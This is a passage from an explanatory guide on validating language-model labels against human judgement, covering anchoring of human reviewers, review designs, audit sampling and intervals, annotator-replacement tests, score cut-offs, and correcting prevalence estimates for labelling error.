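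In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on toxic comments, first giving them only the name of the category. Adding definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts corrected just 34.8% of the initial errors. When they supplied a definition from a different dataset, the labels shifted but the models' confidence scores didn't fall. A researcher who had put the wrong definition in the prompt therefore couldn't rely on those scores to reveal the mistake. Errors on familiar concepts may be harder to correct with a definition, since Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found that explicit definitions helped more in specialised fields than in general tasks.

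Training can reduce the problem. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026), a standard model kept 17% of its original F1 after the definitions were reassigned, and a model with ordinary instruction training kept 21%. A model trained specifically to use definitions kept 68%.

Mamaev and colleagues ran the closest test on a current commercial model, using realistic definitions instead of scrambled ones. They collected competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, from published codebooks and studies. They also paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules, to measure the effect of wording alone. For every concept and all three models, switching definitions changed more labels than paraphrasing did. With Claude Sonnet 5, two definitions of protest led to different labels for 47.1% of the texts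 on average, compared with 12.0% for two wordings of the same definition.

Some labels clearly changed for the right reason. In one report, about a dozen people outside a high school demanded that a school board member resign. All three models counted this as a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants and rejected it under one that requires at least 50, citing that minimum.

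However, the models did not apply the definitions perfectly. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that the stricter one required the target to die, so any text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. Yet 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts that a model accepted under the stricter definition did not get the same label under the looser one. For Sonnet, some of this may be random variation, since 12% of its assassination labels changed in a small rerun with the same prompt.

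This result is more encouraging than the audit's, but the study tested something different. The possible answers were "include", "exclude" and "indeterminate", so no category name could conflict with the definition. A newer model may adjust the boundaries of "protest" as instructed but still fail to apply a definition that contradicts the word's usual meaning. The study also had no reference labels, so it shows that the labels depend on the definition but not how often they are correct under it.

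Sonnet labelled between 8.8% and 72.0% of the same texts as protests, depending on which of five definitions it received. Definitions that produced more protest labels with one model also did so with the other two. The texts include many deliberately chosen borderline cases, so the range would probably be narrower in an ordinary sample. Still, the person who chooses the definition may influence the count more than the person or model that applies it.

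### "A person approved it"

If a model may not apply the definition, an obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each label. People then often treat the approved label as a human judgement. The argument has three premises and an intermediate conclusion:

1. A person saw the item and the model's suggested label.
2. The person formed a view of the item that did not depend on the suggestion.
3. If the suggestion had differed from that view, the person would have changed it.
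4. The approved label is therefore the one that the person would have given alone.

This is supposed to show that the label is a human judgement, as good as any other for training or testing a model.

An organisation can do a lot to make the first and third premises true. It can show reviewers the whole text, make correcting a label as easy as accepting it, and pay for time rather than for the number of approvals. It's much harder to get reviewers to judge independently once they have seen an answer, because a first answer influences later judgements, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

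Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this pull in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main task, workers used a codebook of 20 labels to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options in the form.

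| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five people gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

(The last two rows compare the unaided group only with the group that saw a plain list of tags.)

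People who saw suggestions took longer than the unaided group, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they don't seem to have approved labels without reading. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many they accepted.

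GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its average F1 rose by 0.32 only because the people's labels had moved closer to GPT-4's. On whether a speaker mentioned health education by community organisations, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A developer who tested GPT-4 against the assisted labels would conclude that it was good at a task on which unaided people mostly disagreed with it. The assisted labels would also change what a researcher learned from the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated in the unaided labels, but tied for second most common in the assisted ones.

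These were crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might be less swayed by a model's suggestions. The little evidence on experts is not reassuring. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned 20 topics to paragraphs from long interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa and expressed as a percentage, was 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. Agreement rose for every specialist, though the increase ranged from less than 3 points to 55.

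Here the suggestions did save time. Excluding one specialist who had been interrupted, average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, an increase of 133.5%. One of the remaining three sped up only from 110 to 130 words a minute, and another from 87 to 330. Choosing among 20 topics for every paragraph of an hour-long interview is slow, so a suggestion may save more effort there than on a short excerpt. With four people and four interviews, the size of either effect is very uncertain.

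Neither experiment shows whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, because neither had a standard independent of both the people and the model. But the second premise fails either way, because many of the approved labels differ from those the same kinds of people gave when they worked alone.

The argument conflates two things that people want from a human judgement, a decision that someone has the right to make and will answer for, and independent evidence of what the correct label is. An authorized reviewer can provide the decision even after seeing a suggestion, just as a judge can make a ruling that a lawyer proposed. The reviewer must have time to read the item, the power to change the label, and a way to be contacted later. But a label approved this way is weak evidence of the correct label, especially for judging the model that suggested it. It can therefore be a legitimate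 database entry and still be unsuitable for a test set.

### Three ways to arrange the review

The main designs differ in when people see the model's label and in how many items they look at.

| Design | What people do | Errors most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | label the item, then compare with the model and settle differences | mistakes that the person and the model share |
| Review every item | check each suggested label against the item | wrong suggestions that look plausible |
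| Review disagreements | check only items on which the automatic labels differ | mistakes that all the automatic labels share |

The benefit of having a person label items before seeing the model's labels depends on whether the two make mistakes independently. Suppose there are two categories, a model mislabels 80 of 1,000 items, and a person working alone mislabels 100, with independent mistakes. The two disagree on 164 items and make the same mistake on only 8. If another person settles the disagreements with 90% accuracy, about 24 errors remain in total. If a reviewer instead checks all of the model's labels, notices half of the wrong ones and never changes a correct one, 40 errors remain. Labelling first leaves fewer errors in this example, but it requires 1,000 full judgements and 164 further decisions, and the advantage shrinks or disappears if the person and the model tend to make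 the same mistakes.

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, used this order at the language-learning company Duolingo and cited both anchoring experiments as a reason. The task was to label what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as age group or diet, in eleven languages. One annotator per language labelled the sentences before considering any model output. A senior expert then checked random items and some of those on which the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

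GPT-4o still had some influence, because it had earlier helped to expand the guidelines. It had looked for patterns in samples of labelled sentences, and language experts had reviewed its suggestions and combined them into one document. Labelling first protects individual labels from anchoring, but not the definitions. If a model's definition of "adult" enters the guidelines, every annotator who follows them will apply it. This makes it even more important that the people who approve the guidelines have a mandate and consider the definitions carefully.

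Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, used language models to sort 257 papers by the evaluation concerns they raise, with a set of 22 tags. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 assigned exactly the same tags to 217 papers, and GPT-6 Astra settled the other 40. The researchers then checked every paper's tags against the source text and looked for missing ones. They had already summarised each paper by hand, which should have given them some view of their own before they saw the tags. They recorded their corrections but don't report how many there were. That number would have indicated how often the models were wrong, though a low one could also mean that the reviewers had accepted plausible mistakes.

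Reviewing only disagreements takes much less work than reviewing every label. In *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues (2026) looked for papers based on language models among 1,918 conference papers. They compared a keyword search with labels from GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and settled the 171 disagreements by hand. Nobody checked the other 1,747 papers, so, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a paper that all three sources missed would remain undetected.

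For a second task, the researchers did check some of the labels on which the models agreed. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 488 papers by whether they used open models, commercial ones or both, and gave the same usable answer for 404. The researchers inspected 81 of these and corrected the 3 errors they found (3.7%). At that rate, about 12 of the 323 uninspected papers would also have wrong labels, but with only three errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 or 3 to more than 30.

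An error rate of 3.7% may be acceptable for describing trends. The important difference between the tasks is that Williams and colleagues know roughly how many errors remain in the second but have no estimate for the first.

### Omissions by people and by models

Defenders of assisted labelling reasonably reply to the anchoring experiments that unaided people overlook things. Someone considering 20 labels for every excerpt will forget some, and a suggested label takes only a moment to check. In Duolingo's data, the sentence "My grandchildren are playing a lot" should have the labels "elderly" and "adult", but an annotator could easily mark only the first. Gao and colleagues report that models helped them find overlooked cases, and Jaworski and Sutton suspected that their classifier did too.

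On this view, at least some of the shift in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues was an improvement. The 15 additional excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" might be cases that the unaided group overlooked, doubtful suggestions that people accepted, or some of each. To find out, experts would need to read those excerpts without knowing which labels came from GPT-4.

Reviewers are less likely to catch labels the model leaves out, because its suggestions draw their attention to the labels that are there. In an earlier stage of the study by Choi and colleagues, four specialists drew up the list of topics. The two who worked unaided ended up with 27 topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list of 22 ended up with 12, and mostly merged or deleted topics rather than adding any. After discussion, all four agreed on 20 topics, 5 of which were missing entirely from GPT-4's list. One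 of the missing topics was policing and surveillance, which the specialists insisted on keeping even though it took up only a small part of the interviews. The three errors that Williams and colleagues found were also omissions. Each paper had used both open and commercial models, but the two language models labeling the papers had agreed on only one kind.

Having the person label each item before seeing the model's labels can keep much of the benefit without the anchoring. The software stores the person's answer, then shows any labels the model would add, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The first answer remains available as an independent judgement for scoring the model, while the final answer includes labels the person had overlooked. Labels that both the person and the model missed still go unnoticed. The method also saves little or no labour, because the person has to read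 every item in full. On a dataset of millions of items, people could do this only for a sample.

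## How to validate model labels against human judgement

To find out how often a labelling pipeline is wrong, people have to label some of the same items. If a researcher draws these items at random, each with a known probability, they form an audit sample, and the error rate in the sample is an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. A sound validation has seven steps:

1. Decide what the labels are for and how much error that use can bear, and write this down before looking at any results.
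2. Draw items at random from everything the pipeline processed, including what it discarded.
3. Have at least two people label the items independently, using the codebook and without seeing the model's labels, which would anchor them.
4. Measure how often these people agree. This is the human baseline.
5. Settle their disagreements (adjudication) to get the reference labels.
6. Use some of the items to improve the prompt, and keep the rest aside until the prompt, model and post-processing are final.
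7. Compare the stored labels with the reference labels on the items kept aside, and report the results for each category and subgroup, with intervals.

Few published validations include all of these steps. The pilot study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026 does some of them well, and it reports enough detail to show how omitting the others weakened the validation.

### Ten incidents, two reviewers, eight models

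The Initiative's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database under five taxonomies: severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, domain of risk and subdomain. For the pilot, eight models and two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers worked independently, using the raw reports and the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus label for each rating.

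Weighted kappa between the two reviewers was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for EU risk level. On severity, cause and domain, several models matched the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. On subdomain, the models that fell short did so by about one incident. On EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

The Initiative also ran each model three times on each incident. The average share of ratings that repeated across runs ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku was the least consistent model, but it was one of the three that most clearly beat the human baseline on the severity taxonomy.

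Using independent reviewers, a baseline and consensus labels is good practice. The weaknesses are the small sample of ten incidents, the comparison with the baseline, and a prompt revision that used the test incidents. The Initiative acknowledges that the sample is small and plans a larger study with held-out incidents.

### Which items to check

The Initiative chose the ten incidents by risk domain rather than at random, taking one from each of seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. This guarantees that every domain appears, but a rare domain makes up 10% of the score however rare it is in the database. Weighting each domain by its share of the database can correct for this if the incidents within each domain were drawn at random. But one incident from a domain is not enough to estimate how much the results vary within it.

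A random sample must also include items the pipeline rejected. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) studied how language researchers use human judges to evaluate generated text, and had three models vote on which papers were relevant. Of 3,620 papers about generating long texts, the models kept 1,891 and rejected 1,729 that they labelled as having no human evaluation. The researchers read 50 of the rejected papers and found that 3 did contain human evaluation. They also read 356 of the kept papers and found that 284 were relevant.

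The models' recall is about 94% when each sample is scaled up to the group it was drawn from. Of the 50 papers sampled from the 1,729 that the models rejected, 3 were relevant, which implies about 104 missed papers in the whole group. The 284 relevant papers in the other sample scale up to about 1,509, so the models kept about 1,509 of 1,613 relevant papers. Pooling the samples without scaling would give a recall of 99% (284 of 287), which is too high because the samples cover very different fractions of their groups. The 94% is still rough, because 3 out of 50 is compatible with anything from about 36 to 280 missed papers.

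### How many items to check

If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly drawn labels is correct, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the share in the whole dataset, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the model labels 9 out of 10 incidents correctly, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%, so it could be mislabelling anywhere from about 2% to 40% of incidents.

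Larger samples quickly narrow the interval for overall accuracy, but rare categories remain a problem. The last two columns of this table are based on a hypothetical category that contains 5% of the items, with the model finding 80% of those.

| Items in the sample | Interval for 90% accuracy | Expected cases of the rare category | Interval for 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 0 or 1 | – |
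| 100 | 83–94% | 5 | 38–96% |
| 300 | 86–93% | 15 | 55–93% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 50 | 67–89% |

A sample of 300 items is enough to show that a pipeline is roughly 90% accurate. But if a category makes up 5% of the items, the sample will contain only about 15 cases of it, too few to tell whether the pipeline finds nearly all of them or barely half. Sampling more of the items that the model put in the category helps to measure precision but helps little with recall, because the missed cases are scattered among the items with other labels.

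Researchers often plan a sample by choosing a margin of error. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 items, and fewer if the dataset is small. *SEMODS* (González, Franch and Martínez-Fernández, 2026) used these settings for a catalogue of AI models that help with software engineering, with a separate sample for each of five types of activity and 1,346 items in total. The margin applies to a share of the whole sample, so it doesn't hold for a share calculated within a category that appears only 15 times.

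Researchers seem to choose many sample sizes out of habit. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full. Among the papers that reported how many items people judged, the median was 170. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

The number of ratings can also make a sample look larger than it is. In the pilot, severity of harm has 100 ratings because each incident gets a score for each of ten types of harm. A reviewer who misunderstands one report may get several of its ten scores wrong, so these ratings carry less information than 100 ratings of different incidents would.

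Weighted kappa is especially unstable with ten items. Suppose the consensus places seven incidents at the second of four risk levels and three at the third. A model that puts one incident from each level in the other, and gets the remaining eight right, has a weighted kappa of 0.52. If it also rates another second-level incident at the fourth level, kappa falls to 0.14. The exact values therefore mean little, but four scores below zero out of eight are a sign that something was wrong with the prompt or the taxonomy.

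### Comparing like with like

A model's agreement with people is best judged against how often people agree with each other. If two careful people agree on 70% of items, a model that agrees with each of them on 68% is doing well, but 68% would be poor if they agreed on 95%. Low human agreement also matters in itself, because a model can match people who agree at only 0.31 and still produce severity ratings too imprecise for most uses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes its reviewers' disagreements to differences in experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that call for judgement.

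When one person does most of the labelling, there is little human agreement to use as a baseline. In *SEMODS*, the first author labelled all 1,346 items and two colleagues labelled 10% of them. On the other 90%, the model's kappa therefore measures how well the model reproduces one person's judgement.

The pilot compared the models with the consensus of two reviewers, but compared the reviewers with each other. These comparisons are not equivalent, because a consensus is usually more accurate than either reviewer alone, so a good labeller can match it more easily. Suppose there are two categories, and that two reviewers and a model each label 80% of items correctly, with independent errors. Suppose also that when the reviewers disagree, they reach the right answer through discussion 90% of the time.

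| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reviewer A and reviewer B | 68% |
| Model and reviewer A | 68% |
| Model and consensus | 76% |
| A new reviewer and consensus | 76% |
| Reviewer A and consensus | 84% |

The reviewers are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. They settle nine tenths of the other 32% correctly by discussion, which makes the consensus right on about 93% of items. The model is exactly as accurate as each reviewer, yet it agrees with the consensus 8 points more often than the reviewers agree with each other, which is the human baseline. A model that was right on only 71% of items would match that baseline.

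Measuring each reviewer against the consensus is the opposite mistake. Reviewer A scores 84% because A helped write the consensus labels. A fair comparison scores either the model against each reviewer's original labels, or both the model and another person, who took no part in the discussion, against the consensus.

The pilot's comparison therefore favours the models by an unknown amount. A model that "met the human baseline" may be a somewhat worse labeller than either reviewer. The Initiative could check this without new labelling, because it has the reviewers' original answers.

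### Keeping test items away from the prompt

After the poor results on EU risk level, the Initiative had Claude Opus 4.6 read the reasoning behind the models' ratings, especially ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. It tested each separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies, on the same ten incidents.

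The best score among several prompts on a small sample is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose a model is right on 60% of incidents. With any one prompt, it has a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. With six prompts and independent results, the chance that at least one reaches eight is 67%. Similar prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same incidents, so the actual inflation is smaller. But the clarifications also came from errors on these ten incidents, so they are likely to fit them better than the next ten.

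The revision may still have been a good idea. The models had trouble telling the risk levels apart, so some of the clarifications may well carry over to new incidents. Researchers can use the ten incidents to find what to fix, but they need new ones to test whether the fix worked.

Mei and colleagues refined their prompts on 26 papers and tested the final version on another 125, with 25 from each of the five people who had labelled papers. González and colleagues revised their prompts until kappa exceeded 0.8, then ran a second phase on items they had not used for revision. The second phase is the real test. The kappa from the first phase is weak evidence, because the researchers would have kept revising until it exceeded 0.8.

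Even with a new sample for each attempt, repeated attempts make it more likely that a pipeline passes by luck. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (Liang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 6,839 papers on AI and music. Its written procedure required an F1 of at least 0.90, and if the labels missed this target, the researchers would revise the prompts and repeat the process. A pipeline that is really 88% accurate, but must score 90% on 500 new items, has roughly a one in ten chance of passing on a single attempt and about a one in four chance over three. Researchers should therefore report how many rounds there were, or use one final sample that nobody looks at until the revisions are over.

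### Results for each category and subgroup

Liang and colleagues had two people independently label 500 papers by application, such as music generation or health. They agreed at a kappa of 0.93, and the model matched their reconciled labels on 94.6% of the papers. This overall result is strong, but some of the study's main conclusions concern health and governance, which have only 114 and 163 papers in the whole collection. Even if the sample had been split equally among the twelve applications, each would have had about 42 papers. If the model got 38 of those 42 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that application would run from 78% to 96%.

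One average can also combine tasks that a model does well with tasks it can't do. Calderon and colleagues examined model labels for five features of skin lesions. The models did well enough on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but had trouble with shape features, such as an irregular border. Someone who needs only the colour labels could use them.

If users will compare groups or periods, the validation needs a sample from each one. A hundred items per sample is enough to detect a large difference in error rates, but not a modest one. If the labels are 90% correct in one sample and 85% in the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 14 percentage points.

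### The alternative annotator test

Even with a fair comparison, someone has to decide how close to the human labels is close enough. Calderon and colleagues answer this with a statistical test of whether using the model is as good a choice as recruiting another person. The researchers recommend having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
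2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators chose the model's label, and what share chose the excluded annotator's label.
3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the excluded annotator does, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the excluded annotator matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
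4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The cost margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers such as students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The recommended correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, keeps the expected share of false wins among all the wins to at most 5%.
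6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators whom the model still beats after the correction. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose three people label 100 items. With the first person left out, the model matches the other two better on 15 items, the excluded person matches them better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. The model did slightly worse, and the test is whether the true gap is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.047. That would normally be significant, but after correcting for three tests, no p-value above 0.027 is, so the model doesn't win. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.007. Any p-value below 0.009 is significant after the correction, so the model wins.

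The same labels can pass or fail depending on whether the researcher calls the annotators experts or trained workers. Nearly all the models that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. They justify the larger margin for experts by the greater savings from replacing them. But people usually hire experts because mistakes are serious, which is a reason for a smaller margin. A researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results and also report the verdict for a smaller one.

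The researchers applied the test to six models from around 2024 and ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of the datasets with plain instructions, and on nine when the prompt included four labelled examples. On a dataset of word associations, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time, but it passed because the crowd workers agreed with each other on only 33% of pairs. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, it failed with an accuracy of 68%, even though the experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Each expert had labelled about 82 items, and this small sample probably contributed to the failure.

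The test has other limits besides the choice of margin. A researcher could make a model look good by recruiting weak annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask for their qualifications and their agreement to be published. Skewed labels are another difficulty. In one dataset, people rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B passed on this task because it also gave mostly top scores, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time. A program that always answered "5" would do well too. (The researchers offer a version that gives rare labels more weight.)

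The test also favors models that agree with the majority of annotators, even when the majority is wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under this test always gives the majority's label.

### A version for scattered labels

In many projects, different people label different items, so no group of annotators can serve as the comparison. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this case. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha drops by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. The drop must therefore be below 0.04 when the human alpha is 0.60, and below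 0.01 when it is 0.90.

The researchers tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). With the best prompting method for each combination, they passed in 95 (47.3%), but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the method using the same items as the test. Passing depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. The human alpha on that dataset was 0.90, and replacing one label in three with a model's reduced it to 0.61 or lower.

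One dataset, a set of small photographs, had independent correct answers, so the researchers could check the test against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often sufficient for their test of whether a model can stand in for a typical annotator overall. However, 100 items will contain only about five cases of a category with 5% prevalence.

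Passing the test also means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A typical annotator may not represent everyone, either. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the annotators together, but only one passed in every group when the researchers tested 13 groups separately by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

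### Cut-offs

Most researchers use a simpler rule and accept the labels if a score exceeds a fixed number. González and colleagues required a kappa above 0.8. Liang and colleagues required a kappa of 0.80 between people, and an accuracy and F1 of 0.90 for the model. Mei and colleagues reported the model's answers only for questions on which its accuracy exceeded 0.75.

One advantage of a fixed cut-off is that a researcher who commits to it in advance can't lower it afterwards. But the same score can reflect very different levels of performance. Mei and colleagues asked a model yes-or-no questions about what each paper reported. All the questions in this table passed their cut-off. The second column comes from the papers they labelled by hand, so the third is approximate for the 125 test papers.

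| What the paper reported | Share of papers with "yes" | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of the human data | 6% | 94% | 90% |
| Ethics review | 11% | 89% | 88% |
| Criteria for selecting annotators | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Payment | 29% | 71% | 78% |
| An agreement score | 46% | 54% | 78% |

The model scored highest on data filtering, where a program that always answered "no" would have done better. Its 78% on agreement scores was lower but reflects much more skill. The model's accuracy was 100% on whether a paper used a power analysis, but none of the hand-labelled papers had used one. This shows that the model gave no false positives, but not that it would detect a power analysis. Recall and precision for the "yes" answers would have revealed these differences. Mei and colleagues do treat the hand labels as their main results and the model's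 answers as supplementary.

A cut-off also turns small differences into a pass or fail. The question of whether people and models had judged the same qualities passed with 76%, while the question of whether a paper used a model as a judge failed with 72%. On 125 papers, these results differ by about five answers, and their 95% intervals overlap widely (68–83% and 64–79%). Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed the cut-off is safer. The lowest accuracy that Liang and colleagues report, 93.55% on 403 papers, would meet this stricter rule for their target of 90%, since a simple interval for it is about 91% to 96%.

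The same labels can also score well on one measure of agreement and poorly on another. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a DeepSeek model to classify papers on AI safety and ethics, and had Google's Gemma 4 repeat the work on a sample. One label recorded whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for the study to keep it. The two models agreed on this label for 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, because 77% of papers passed this check and the models would often have agreed by chance.

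Silva and Oduro also report a value of 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. It estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to a dominant category. A researcher could describe the same result as 85%, 0.79 or 0.46, and which of these passes depends on the rule for accepting labels. The models' decisions are easier to interpret than these measures. The figures imply that the models agreed on rejecting only about a third of the papers that at least one of them would have rejected. This might not matter much if the study needed only a good collection of relevant papers, but it would matter a great deal to someone studying the rejected ones.

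These figures compare two models, so they don't show how often either was right. One of the study's authors labelled only the papers on which the models disagreed, so mistakes that both models made would have gone unnoticed. For this check, the author agreed with DeepSeek on 29 of the 34 disagreements.

It is better to base the cut-off on how the labels will be used. For a search tool whose results people will check by hand, a recall of 95% with a precision of 50% may be excellent. Someone who wants to know whether incidents rose by 10% needs errors that are small compared with 10%, or at least the same in both years. The human baseline shows whether the requirement is realistic. In the study by Mei and colleagues, three of the labellers matched the consensus of two lead researchers 81% of the time on the yes-or-no questions. Requiring 95% from a model would make little sense until people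 could come close to that with an improved codebook.

### What agreement cannot show

All these methods measure how well a model reproduces human labels, so they cannot detect mistakes that people also make. Omar and colleagues name this as a limit of their test, and a kappa of 0.95 has the same limit.

In the pilot, the reviewers and the models read the same reports and followed the same instructions. The reviewers were not allowed to use outside information, which is right for testing whether the models read the reports as people do. But if a newspaper exaggerated an injury, the reviewers and the models will both rate the harm too high, and their agreement will count as a success. EU risk level is a legal category, and the reviewers had backgrounds in AI research, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a regulator or court would classify the incidents the same way.

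Investigators could check the validity of the severity ratings by comparing some of them with hospital records or the findings of official inquiries. To check the EU risk levels, they could ask lawyers who specialise in the Act to classify a sample of the incidents.

Researchers can also test the labels by editing the items. If "hazard" is supposed to record danger, rewriting an alarming story about a delivery robot in a neutral tone should leave its label unchanged. If the label changes, the pipeline is responding to tone. Editing a near miss so that someone breaks a wrist should change the label to "incident".

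## Counting and testing hypotheses with imperfect labels

Once an audit has measured how often the labels are wrong, a researcher can work out how the errors affect a count or comparison and correct for them.

### Counting a rare category

Take 10,000 news reports about delivery robots, of which 500 (5%) describe an incident in which someone was hurt. A pipeline with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% produces these labels:

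| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: incident | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Pipeline: no incident | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |

The pipeline labels 9,475 reports correctly, so its accuracy is 94.75%. But it labels 925 reports as incidents, which makes the measured rate 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate, and 475 of those labels (51%) are wrong. Reports without an incident outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them is enough for wrong incident labels to outnumber correct ones. The usual 95% confidence interval, 8.7% to 9.8%, accounts for chance in which reports the researcher collected, but not for wrong labels.

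Anyone who knows the recall and specificity can work backwards. Write $\theta$ for the true share of incidents, $p$ for the measured share, $q_1$ for recall and $q_0$ for specificity. The measured incidents are the real ones that the pipeline finds plus the false ones that it adds:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

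$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.0925 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.0425}{0.85} = 0.05$$

The formula recovers the 5% exactly, but only because the inputs are exact. If the researcher assumed a specificity of 96%, the formula would give 6.1%, and at 94% it would give 3.9%. Recall matters much less here, since changing it by five points in either direction keeps the answer between 4.7% and 5.3%. A random audit of 500 reports estimates specificity only to within about two percentage points. The formula can also return a negative share if the measured rate is lower than the assumed rate of false positives.

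### Comparing two groups

When the labels have the same error rates in both groups, the measured gap keeps its direction but shrinks, here to 0.85 ($q_0 + q_1 - 1$) of its true size, which makes real differences harder to detect. With 5,000 reports from each of two cities and true incident rates of 5% and 7%, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference about 1% of the time with perfect labels and about 20% of the time with these labels.

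Now let the true rate be 5% in both cities, but suppose that newspapers in the second one like to write that a robot "crashed" when its software froze. The pipeline's specificity there falls to 90%. It measures 9.25% in the first city and 14% in the second, a gap of 4.75 points that comes entirely from differential error. More reports only make it look more certain:

| Reports per city | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a "significant" difference |
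|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 18% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | nearly 100% |

Accuracy over both cities together is still 92.4%, which gives no hint of the problem.

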